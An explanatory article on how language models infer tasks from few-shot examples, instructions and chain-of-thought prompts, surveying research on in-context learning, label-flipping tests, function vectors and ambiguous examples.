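# How language models interpret examples in prompts, and what users must specify

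## Examples, instructions and reasoning steps in a prompt

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users can convey a task by showing examples of inputs with the outputs they want, by writing an instruction that says what the model should do, or by listing the steps that lead from an input to its output. Many prompts combine these methods, and each can leave part of the task unspecified. For example, a set of examples may fit more than one rule, and a list of steps may omit a fact that the later steps depend on.

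When a user shows examples, does the model copy their pattern or work out the task behind them? And when a user wants the model to reason in steps, what must the user decide and state beforehand? Both questions are easier to follow if the reader has some idea of what a language model does with a prompt.

### Continuing a text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the output is complete.

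A language model learns to predict the next token during training. It starts with random parameters (the numerical weights inside the network), so its first guesses are no better than chance. Given "The cat is on the", it should learn to predict something like "mat". After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap between the prediction and the token that really came next. It repeats this over billions of steps on books, websites, articles and computer code. The weights are then fixed, so anything the model does differently from one conversation to the next comes from the text it is given. Researchers call such a change in-context learning. Millière and Buckner describe it as a form of pattern completion, where the model continues text that looks like a familiar kind of problem in a way that fits its training.

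A language model may continue a prompt instead of doing what it asks. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. If a user asks GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well reply with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. This is useless as an answer but sensible as a continuation, since on a web page the user's request could easily be one item in a list of writing exercises. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that this happens because the company trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of Internet text, not to perform the task a user wants.

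Instruction tuning was the remedy. It is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training that changes the weights of a finished model. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote more than 60 existing language datasets as instructions and continued training a model on them. OpenAI relied more heavily on human judgement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three stages:

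1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on imitating them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, trained on these rankings to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards outputs that scored well with the reward model.

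InstructGPT, made by training GPT-3 further, still produced text one token at a time, but an answer was now the likely continuation of a request. OpenAI thought of the extra training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it took less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

Prompts are usually named for the number of examples they contain. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calls a prompt zero-shot if it contains only an instruction, one-shot if it adds a single example, and few-shot if it adds several. Its few-shot prompts typically contained between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window. A handful is more common in ordinary use. The model's weights do not change in any of these settings, whereas conventional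 fine-tuning for a task changes them and needs thousands of examples.

A help page from OpenAI gives a zero-shot and a few-shot prompt for the same task. The zero-shot version reads "Extract keywords from the below text", followed by the text and the word "Keywords:". The few-shot version puts two examples before the new text, each a short passage about a technology company with its keywords listed underneath. The examples show what the zero-shot instruction leaves out, which is that keywords go on one line, separated by commas, and that four to six are enough. They also show that a keyword need not be copied from the passage, because "text processing" appears in the second list but not in the second text. The second list ends with a full stop and the first does not, though the user presumably didn't mean to specify anything about full stops.

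Showing a format with an example can take less time than describing it precisely, as Brown and colleagues noticed early on. Even a person asked for "a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know which columns the table should have or what belongs in it.

A chain-of-thought prompt also shows how to get to the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. Their best-known specimen concerns Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives this question with the bare answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt gives it with the working:

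> He had 5 balls. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11.

(The wording here is slightly condensed.) A new question about apples in a cafeteria follows, and the model should continue in the same manner. An example that includes its steps is called a worked example. The steps come before the answer, which matters because the model writes from left to right and predicts the answer from the text so far, including the steps.

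A model can also be prompted to write out reasoning steps without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave the model no examples and began its answer with "Let's think step by step". The model wrote its reasoning on the first pass. For the second pass, the researchers appended a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and ran the model again to get a clean answer. Kojima and colleagues point out that few-shot prompts can skip the second pass because their examples already end in the right format.

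### One set of examples, two tasks

Suppose a user writes this, with no instruction:

```
apple  → A
banana → B
cherry → C
grape  →
```

Both "write the first letter of the word" and "write the next letter of the alphabet, starting from A and ignoring the word" fit all three examples. If the next word is grape, the first rule gives G and the second gives D. Most people would bet on G, but how confident they should be depends on how common each task is to begin with.

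Following a pattern means continuing some regularity in the examples, while interpreting a task means settling on the rule the user had in mind and applying it to the new input. A model that writes D, the next letter of the alphabet, has followed a pattern, but it has misinterpreted the task if the user wanted first letters. A single output seldom shows which process produced it. The answer G could come from applying the first-letter rule or from repeating a pairing found in the many alphabet books that put a letter beside a fruit.

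The word "pattern" is itself slippery. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes few-shot examples as supplying a pattern that maps inputs to outputs, which is an abstract rule. But a pattern can also be a matter of output format, here a single capital letter with nothing after it. And it can be mere surface wording, as when a model repeats a string that has just appeared. These come apart as soon as one looks at possible outputs for "grape":

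| Output | Repeats a string from the examples | Keeps the format | Fits the first-letter rule | Fits the alphabet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | no | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Grape starts with G." | no | no | yes | no |

The claim that a model "just follows the pattern" can mean different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a model might reproduce the format of its examples without reliably applying the rule they illustrate.

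The fruits were probably in alphabetical order by accident, and users create such patterns without noticing. Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, recommends examples as a reliable way to steer format, tone and structure. It advises users to vary them enough that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns. Listing cherry before apple, or including a plain instruction to write the first letter, would have eliminated the alphabet rule here.

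A model may already have learned the rule in training, or it may have to learn it from the prompt. Taking the first letter of a word is a task that appears in any large model's training data, so the examples may only have to identify it, which is called task recognition. If a user invented a code in which apple gives 7 and banana gives 2, the model would have to learn the link from the prompt, which is called task learning. Brown and colleagues chose the terms zero-shot and few-shot to leave open which of these happens.

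### Deciding what to write down

A different gap appears when the answer takes many steps. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works*, use a puzzle in which a walker moves around a ring of five positions, numbered 0 to 4. The walker starts at position 0 and follows a list of moves, each of which is to stay, go up one or go down one. The task is to find the walker's final position.

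Suppose a walker starts at 0 on a ring of positions numbered 0 to 4, and the moves are up, up, stay, down, down, down. The easy way to find the final position is to write down the position after every move: 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 4. The last move wraps round the ring from 0 to 4, so the answer is 4. Writing down positions is a choice, though it hardly feels like one. A person could instead write down the name of each move, or how many moves remain, but those notes wouldn't show where the walker is, even though they would be true.

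The position is the tracked state of this task, meaning the fact to write down and update as the task proceeds. A step template specifies what each step should record. In one prompt that Zhang and colleagues wrote for the puzzle, the template names a variable called "state", starts it at 0, raises or lowers it with each move, and takes the remainder after division by 5 at the end. Another of their prompts has the model first convert all the moves to +1, 0 or −1 and then add them up. Both procedures are correct on paper, but they differ in what information is available at each step, and the researchers ran experiments to see whether that difference affects a model's results. They expected it to because a model carries intermediate results forward through the text it writes, so a fact missing from the text may be missing from the next step.

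Ordinary examples are little help in deciding what the reasoning steps should record. The prompts for the puzzle include one example, in which the coded moves 0, 1, 2, 1 (stay, up, down, up) give the result 1. It shows the form of the answer but no position between the start and the finish. It also fits the rule "repeat the last number in the list", though the instruction rules out that reading. "Let's think step by step" leaves the choice of what to record to the model, while a structured prompt requires the user to make it and to know enough about the task to choose well.

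### From few-shot prompts to reasoning models

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits GPT-2 with demonstrating the potential of using one model for many tasks without retraining. Its successor, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, made few-shot prompting standard practice in 2020. GPT-3 might answer a request with more requests, so examples were often the most practical way to show what the user wanted. Instruction tuning weakened that reason for using examples, and OpenAI made its instruction-tuned model, InstructGPT, the default on its paid service in January 2022.

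Chain-of-thought prompting appeared in the same month. Nye and colleagues had already used "scratchpads", intermediate computations that a model writes out. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes scratchpads as focused mainly on computer programs. The zero-shot version of chain-of-thought prompting followed in May 2022. For the next couple of years, asking a model to think step by step was among the most familiar advice about prompts.

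Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without being asked. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one such model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave the model separate rewards for correct answers and for putting its thinking between special markers, and used a training template that placed the reasoning before the final answer. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for its successor the company first collected thousands of samples of more conversational thinking, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* describes its o-series models as trained to think for longer, and distinguishes them from its GPT models of the time. According to Microsoft, GPT-4o often benefits from the instruction "Let's think step by step", while o1 and o3-mini reason through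 the steps without it.

By late 2026 written reasoning had become the normal setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to start at medium reasoning effort, or at "low" if they previously used "none" or "minimal". Anthropic's newest models always think, though they adjust how much. Anthropic now treats hand-written chain-of-thought prompting as a fallback for models with thinking switched off. Anthropic's guide also recommends a general request to think thoroughly over a prescribed series of steps, because Claude's reasoning often exceeds what a person would prescribe. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with GPT-4o and its smaller version, instead wanted users who understood the task to supply the step template.

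## How a model works out a task from examples

The three fruit examples (apple → A, banana → B, cherry → C) fit both "write the first letter of the word" and "write the next letter of the alphabet". A language model given these examples must still assign a probability to every token that could follow "grape →". One influential account treats those probabilities as an average over the tasks that could have produced the examples, weighted by how likely each task is given the examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) developed this account mathematically, and other researchers have been testing and amending it since.

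### Inference over candidate tasks

Bayesian inference is a procedure for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For examples in a prompt, the formula is:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

P(task) is the prior, the probability of a task before any examples appear. For a language model, it depends roughly on how common the task was in the training text. P(examples | task) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing exactly these examples if this were the task. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so multiplying the two numbers for each candidate task and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probability of each task given the examples.

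Suppose the first-letter rule has a prior of 0.7, the alphabet rule has a prior of 0.3, and no other rule is possible. To allow for slips, suppose each rule produces the letter it predicts 96% of the time and each of the other 25 letters 0.16% of the time. Both rules then give each of the three examples, "apple → A", "banana → B" and "cherry → C", a probability of 0.96. Together the examples multiply both priors by 0.96³, so the odds stay at 7 to 3.

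A further example, "plum → P", has a probability of 0.96 under the first-letter rule but only 0.0016 under the alphabet rule, where the answer would be D. Multiplying these by the rules' prior probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.96 = 0.672 and 0.3 × 0.0016 = 0.00048, so the odds are now 1,400 to 1 in favor of the first-letter rule.

| Examples in the prompt | First-letter rule | Alphabet rule |
|---|---|---|
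| None | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| apple → A, banana → B, cherry → C | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The same three, then plum → P | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| The same three, then plum → D | 0.004 | 0.996 |

If a user had added date → D, elderberry → E and fig → F instead of the plum, all six examples would be correct, but the odds would still be 7 to 3. However many examples a user adds, the odds between the two rules change only if the rules disagree on at least one of them. The fruits in alphabetical order still show the format and rule out "write the last letter".

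On this account, the model predicts an output by averaging over the tasks, weighting each by its probability. With only the first three examples, the output for "grape" is G with a probability of about 0.67 and D with a probability of about 0.29. Software that always picks the most probable token would write G every time, so the answers alone wouldn't show a user that the prompt was ambiguous.

Xie and colleagues suggest that training on next-token prediction produces this ability because ordinary documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model predicts the next word better if it has inferred what kind of document it is reading. The researchers call the hidden property that shapes a document a latent concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the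 highest probability on "Polish", as expected if it has inferred that each name is followed by a nationality.

The prompt is still unusual text, because real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues therefore had to show that a model can infer the right concept despite such joins. In their proof, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one after n examples is exp(n·r), where r is the average per-example log of the wrong concept's likelihood divided by the right one's. If r is negative, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. This happens when the information within each example that separates the concepts exceeds the noise from the joins, a condition they call distinguishability. Fruits in alphabetical order give r = 0 for the two letter rules, so the rules' relative weight stays at 1 however many examples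 the prompt contains.

The researchers also trained small networks on artificial documents generated from latent concepts. The networks learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. But the theory describes an idealised model that matches its training data perfectly, and it assumes that the right task is among the concepts in that data. The second assumption matters in practice because a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever examples the user supplies. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several later theories that relax these assumptions.

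A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes a written instruction as an explicit observation of the concept that the examples show only indirectly. The instruction "Write the first letter" serves the same purpose as the plum example, at least when the instruction and the examples do not contradict each other.

### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Researchers tested these ideas by tampering with the examples. Most of the tests used classification, where the output is one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. With correct labels, task recognition (from training) and task learning (from the prompt) lead to the same answers. Changing the labels pulls them apart:

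| Labels in the prompt | "A moving film" | "Dull throughout" | What the result can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | Whether examples help at all |
| Random | negative | negative | Whether the model needs correct pairs |
| Flipped | negative | positive | Whether the pairs outweigh the words' usual meaning |
| Unrelated | foo | bar | Whether the model can learn the pairs from the prompt |

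In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They count these as 12 models because they obtained each model's answers in two ways, one comparing the probability of each label given the text and the other comparing the probability of the text given each label. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but the largest models were tested on only six. Each prompt normally held 16 examples.

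Models did better with correctly labeled examples than with no examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Labels that were always wrong sometimes lowered scores more. With them, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, dropped nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

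Other changes lowered accuracy more. When Min and colleagues replaced the input texts with random sentences from an outside collection, accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. The examples therefore seem to have mostly shown the model what kind of text to expect, which labels to choose from and what format to use.

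This fits the Bayesian account fairly well. The Stanford AI Lab post treats the inputs, the labels, the format and the pairing of inputs with labels as separate pieces of evidence about the task. Random labels corrupt only the pairing, and a model trained on thousands of film reviews can identify the task without it. The experiment can't show whether a model would use the pairing when nothing else identified the task, because the label words always revealed it.

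In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt, usually with 16 examples per class, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the reversed labels should score below the 50% expected from guessing, while one that ignores them should keep its original accuracy. Small models' accuracy barely changed. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% across the datasets. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model followed the reversed labels most of the time but not always.

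Even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about the level of guessing. This helps to reconcile the two studies, because GPT-3 was the largest model that Min and colleagues tested. Their result was also less general than it first appeared. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse at tasks they could otherwise do.

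Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so models could not rely on the labels' meaning. This reduced small models' accuracy greatly and large models' accuracy only slightly. On one hard dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, only the largest of Google's PaLM models, with 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing.

Instruction tuning had two effects in these tests. It improved task learning, as the smallest instruction-tuned PaLM beat its untuned counterpart by 9.6 points with foo and bar as labels. But with fully flipped labels, the accuracy of untuned PaLM models went as low as 31%, while the tuned ones never fell below guessing. In Bayesian terms, the tuning seems to have raised the prior on the usual meaning of "positive" more than it improved the use of examples. It cannot have this effect in every model,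 because text-davinci-002 was instruction-tuned too.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, and measured them separately. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets. To measure task recognition, they gave the examples random labels. To measure task learning, they used numbers, letters or symbols as labels and removed all wording that described the task. They randomly reassigned these labels for every prompt because they had found that models learn in training to associate even "0" with "negative".

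Even the smallest GPT-3 model showed some task recognition, scoring about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled examples. Larger models and more examples didn't raise the random-label scores much, but they did improve task learning. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did just as well when arbitrary numbers replaced the real labels, though the largest LLaMA did not. This improvement was slower for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for classifying sentiment, presumably because a model must be able to make a distinction before it can attach a new symbol to it.

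All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about models of 2026. The lasting contribution is the distinction between two abilities, since a correct answer on an ordinary few-shot prompt doesn't show which one the model used. Later researchers made similar changes to the reasoning steps in worked examples.

### Tasks that training did not supply

Arbitrary labels are hard to explain if a model merely selects a task it already knows. No web page labels film reviews with randomly chosen tokens, so the task "write this token for praise and that one for complaint" should have a prior probability of zero. Pan and colleagues noted that the idea could still hold if task learning is itself an advanced kind of recognition, in which the model maps a new pattern onto something familiar.

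In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly by comparing three hypotheses. The first, task selection, is that the model picks one task from those in its training. The second, meta-learning, is that training has given the model a general learning procedure, which it runs on the examples. The third, their own proposal, is that the model chains together tasks it knows and can perform new ones that way.

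Researchers replaced the labels of three datasets with arbitrary tokens and tested LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was near chance with few examples and rose above 80% as the number of examples grew. A model that could only select among tasks from its training should have stayed at chance.

Evidence against meta-learning comes from a test that kept the labels but consistently replaced the words of the inputs. A general learning procedure should do about as well on these inputs as on the originals, since the link between inputs and labels remains. LLaMA-2 stayed at or below chance, even when the examples filled the whole prompt. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, reached about 50% on the same examples, against 41% for guessing. This test is less decisive than the other one because a learning procedure that relied on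 word meanings would also fail on reviews whose words had lost their meaning. The result therefore counts mainly against procedures that treat text as arbitrary symbols.

The evidence for chaining is more indirect. In chaining, a model that labels reviews with arbitrary tokens first judges the sentiment, then translates "positive" into the assigned token. If models work this way, they should label more accurately when the translation alone is easier for them to learn. Li and colleagues tested 500 random translations and found a modest correlation (0.34 to 0.42) between performance on the translation alone and on the full task. Familiar translations were also easier than random ones. On DBpedia, a dataset with many classes, LLaMA-2 scored 59.8% with random replacements, 84.5% with antonyms and 95.8% with synonyms. Li and colleagues tested only LLaMA-2, and they concede that their formal definitions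 are incomplete.

In the fruit example, a chained task would map each fruit to the position of its first letter in the alphabet (apple → 1, banana → 2, plum → 16). Few documents pair fruits with these numbers, but taking a first letter and numbering the alphabet are both common. If the candidate tasks include chains of known tasks, a new task can still have a prior above zero. The Stanford AI Lab post makes a similar suggestion about an experiment by Rong, in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports.

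Prior knowledge from training can also mislead a model. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of whole numbers below 100, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud". If the pairs are plotted as points on a grid, a straight line divides the two classes, and the researchers could set its angle. They put the examples in a prompt for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and separately fine-tuned the same model on the same examples in the same order. After up to 200 examples per class, the two methods reached similar accuracy.

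With examples in the prompt, the model's dividing line was biased towards 45 degrees, the angle at which the task is just to say which number is larger. The model's line was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60. Fine-tuning produced a similar but weaker bias. The bias towards comparing numbers also appeared in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, which suggests that it comes from something general in language data. Confavreux and colleagues consider their results most consistent with inference that uses priors from training.

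The order of the examples could keep Llama 3 from doing the task at all. When the labels strictly alternated (Baz, Rud, Baz, Rud), the model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the next label in the alternation, even if the prompt had already given that pair the other label. As with the alphabet rule, alternation fits the examples as well as the dividing line does, and it is presumably much more familiar than a line at 30 degrees. A longer repeating pattern of eight labels had little or no effect. Users who alternate good and bad cases to keep the classes balanced would do well to shuffle them.

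### Asking the model for the rule

A researcher can look for evidence of an inferred task in a model's answers, but can also ask the model to state the rule. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2023) showed models five examples and told them that someone had given a friend an instruction and the five inputs, and that the friend had written the outputs. The models had to complete the sentence "The instruction was". The 24 tasks included taking the first letter of a word, forming plurals, translating and making a sentence more formal.

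The researchers scored each instruction by giving it to InstructGPT with new inputs and no examples, then checking the outputs. Instructions written by people scored 66.4 on average, those by InstructGPT 43.6 (65.7% of the human score) and those by the original GPT-3 6.5 (9.8%). InstructGPT may have had some advantage because it also carried out the instructions.

Few-shot prompts could reach 80% accuracy or more on most of these tasks, so GPT-3 may have inferred something about them even though it failed to describe them. Doing a task and describing it are separate abilities, though people use "interpret" for both. Even a model that states the right rule may not have used it when it answered.

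Honovich and colleagues also ran into examples that fit more than one task. If "The coffee is too hot" gives "The, too, hot", the task could be to list the words that contain a T or the words with three letters. They found that five examples were usually enough to identify the task for the tasks they tested, and suspected that more complicated tasks would need more.

### Looking for the task inside the network

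Another approach is to search the network for something that represents the task. Inside a model, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that the successive layers revise. Attention heads are the components that move information from one token's position to another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry the task from the examples to the point where the model answers. Their method, with finding antonyms as the task, goes like this:

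1. Give the model many few-shot prompts for antonyms that it answers correctly. Record what each head outputs at the last token, and average each head's outputs over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate antonyms. The model now gives the right answer a lower probability.
3. While the model reads a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers. Repeat this for every head and for many tasks.
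4. Keep the heads with the largest effect, and add up their averages for antonyms. The sum is the function vector for that task.
5. Give the model a new word with no examples, and add the function vector to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the layers.

In GPT-J, a function vector built from just 10 of the 448 heads raised accuracy on six simple tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% without any examples in the prompt. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only inputs that the model could answer correctly with ten examples, so these percentages show how much of its few-shot ability the vector restored.

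The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J almost never continued a sentence about a word's meaning with the word's opposite, but with the antonym vector it did so in roughly half to two-thirds of cases, depending on the wording. A function vector often contains information about which words are suitable outputs, but that information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector. Adding the vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers after the one where it is added.

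This is better evidence than a correct answer that the model inferred the task, because the new prompt has no examples to copy. But the tasks were simple, such as capital cities, plurals and French translations, and the models knew them from training. So the vectors may show only how a model stores a task it has recognized.

Other researchers have varied the method. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes task vectors, which come from the token's whole vector rather than from selected heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that task vectors and function vectors carried similar information and were effective mostly at the colon just before an answer. The researchers could not get function vectors to work in this way on Google's Gemma 3 models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation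 Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) avoids the search in step 3 by ranking heads by how much their output on the task's prompts differs from what would be expected based on ordinary text.

The prompts "Japan, Tokyo; Chile, Santiago; Egypt" and "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt" should both produce "Cairo". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples and instructions put a model into the same state. They extracted function vectors from both, on about 50 tasks. Instead of shuffled examples, they used uninformative text of similar length, such as encyclopedia sentences or instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%.

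Instructions and examples mostly relied on different heads. Of the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt, seven were shared in Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters and four in Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which gives some support to the common practice of combining an instruction with examples. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked as well, so part of the gain may come from the stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues tested fairly small models and cannot rule out a shared representation that their method missed. Still, their results count against the idea that an instruction and a set of examples simply activate the same stored task.

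*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) used instructions without example outputs to test the claim that language models only recombine superficial patterns. The researchers described invented languages in words, choosing rules whose correct results look unlike ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, a Qwen model with and without written reasoning, OLMo and an untuned Llama.

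One set of prompts listed letter pairs that are rare in English. Some of these prompts asked for a story in ordinary English, and others presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that merely echoed its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in both. In GPT-4o's typical story, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs when the prompt asked for ordinary English and 57% when it asked for the new language. Qwen with reasoning and OLMo showed similar gaps, but the untuned Llama did not reliably distinguish the two prompts. On harder rules for translating into an invented language, some models matched the answer key exactly.

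Echoing cannot explain this gap, because the same strings had different effects depending on the instructions given about them. The prompts held no examples, so the experiment shows that models can apply an unfamiliar rule when it is stated, not that they can infer one from inputs and outputs. The tests with arbitrary labels examine that ability more directly.

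## When examples are ambiguous or contradict the instruction

Suppose an employee wants a language model to write commands that create storage buckets on Amazon's cloud service, and gives it two examples. Both happen to be for people with Japanese names, and both put the bucket in an Amazon region in Japan. The next request is for Margaret Richards. Her bucket could go in the same region, or the region could depend on the person's name.

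In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave prompts like this to text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's early instruction-tuned models. The model sometimes replaced the Japanese region with another, typically in the US or Europe, and did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. A user could easily miss such an error in a long command. Adding one example that paired the Japanese region with a name of a given national origin almost eliminated the problem for other names of that origin.

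### Examples that fit two rules

Tamkin and colleagues built a benchmark, AmbiBench, to study this kind of coincidence. Each of its sentences has two features that could determine the label:

```
The hawk is in the canyon.      → X
The director is in the museum.  → Y
The hiker is in the meadow.     →
```

The label X could stand for animals or for outdoor places. The hiker is a human outdoors, so the animal rule gives Y and the outdoor rule gives X. Some prompts began with an instruction that named the feature. Others replaced the feature's name with "[category withheld]", so the model could only guess which rule was intended.

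When they weren't told the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected. The exception was a task about negation, where people scored 100%, presumably because a "not" stands out. Once told the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003 came close, but the original GPT-3 and smaller models trained with human feedback did poorly. So a plain one-line instruction was enough only for models that were both large and trained with human feedback.

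In a second test, the prompt again left out which feature mattered, but the number of examples grew to 20 and the two features varied independently. The first example can't separate the features, because the meaning of X and Y is still unknown. Each later example has a one-half chance of separating them. The chance that n examples still fit both rules is therefore 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 in 16 after five examples and 1 in 512 after ten. An ideal learner would rarely need more than a handful. Text-davinci-002 did better than the 96 human participants but fell well short of the ideal.

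The original GPT-3 caught up after fine-tuning on just 272 ambiguous prompts, even on features that were not in those prompts. Fine-tuning on similar prompts without the ambiguity had no such effect. This suggests that a model can learn to use the examples that separate two rules, and that ordinary practice at the task does not teach this skill.

The two features in an AmbiBench sentence are about equally natural as tasks. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied less evenly matched features, such as whether a review is positive and whether it ends in an exclamation mark. Each prompt had 16 examples, labeled 0 or 1, in which the two features always agreed. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 inputs where the features disagreed.

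Both GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 strongly tended to use sentiment rather than features such as length or punctuation. When the input was a pair of texts, GPT-3 tended to use shallow features, such as whether the texts used the same words, while text-davinci-002 used the question the dataset was built for, such as whether one sentence follows from the other. Neither model had a clear tendency to use a comment's toxicity over features such as the religion it mentioned, or the reverse.

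Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature in four ways. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", added an instruction, added an explanation to every example, or replaced half of the examples with ones that separated the two rules. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the less usual feature, averaged over features and datasets. A score of 50% means no preference.

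| Change to the prompt | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label words | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanation in each example | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Half the examples separate the rules | 65.5 | 51.6 |

With eight separating examples, text-davinci-002 still used the intended feature only about half the time on average, although any one of the examples was enough to rule out the usual feature. Results varied widely by feature. When the intended feature was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, meaningful labels raised the model's score from 28.7% to 95.5%. When it was word overlap between two sentences, an instruction lowered the score from 39.2% to 35.4%, and separating examples raised it only to 51.9%. One extra example may therefore fix a prompt about cloud regions, where the model had no settled preference,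 but even eight may not be enough when the user wants something that the model rarely treats as a task.

### Ambiguous examples in newer models

These results are from OpenAI models of 2020 to 2022, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the basic effect has lasted. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) includes a direct comparison on models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. For each of two tasks, the researchers prepared ten examples that several rules could explain and ten that pointed to a single rule. They then built prompts with two, four or eight examples from one set or the other. The examples that pointed to a single rule gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes the same comparison in nearly the same words, so the two papers should probably count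 as one piece of evidence.

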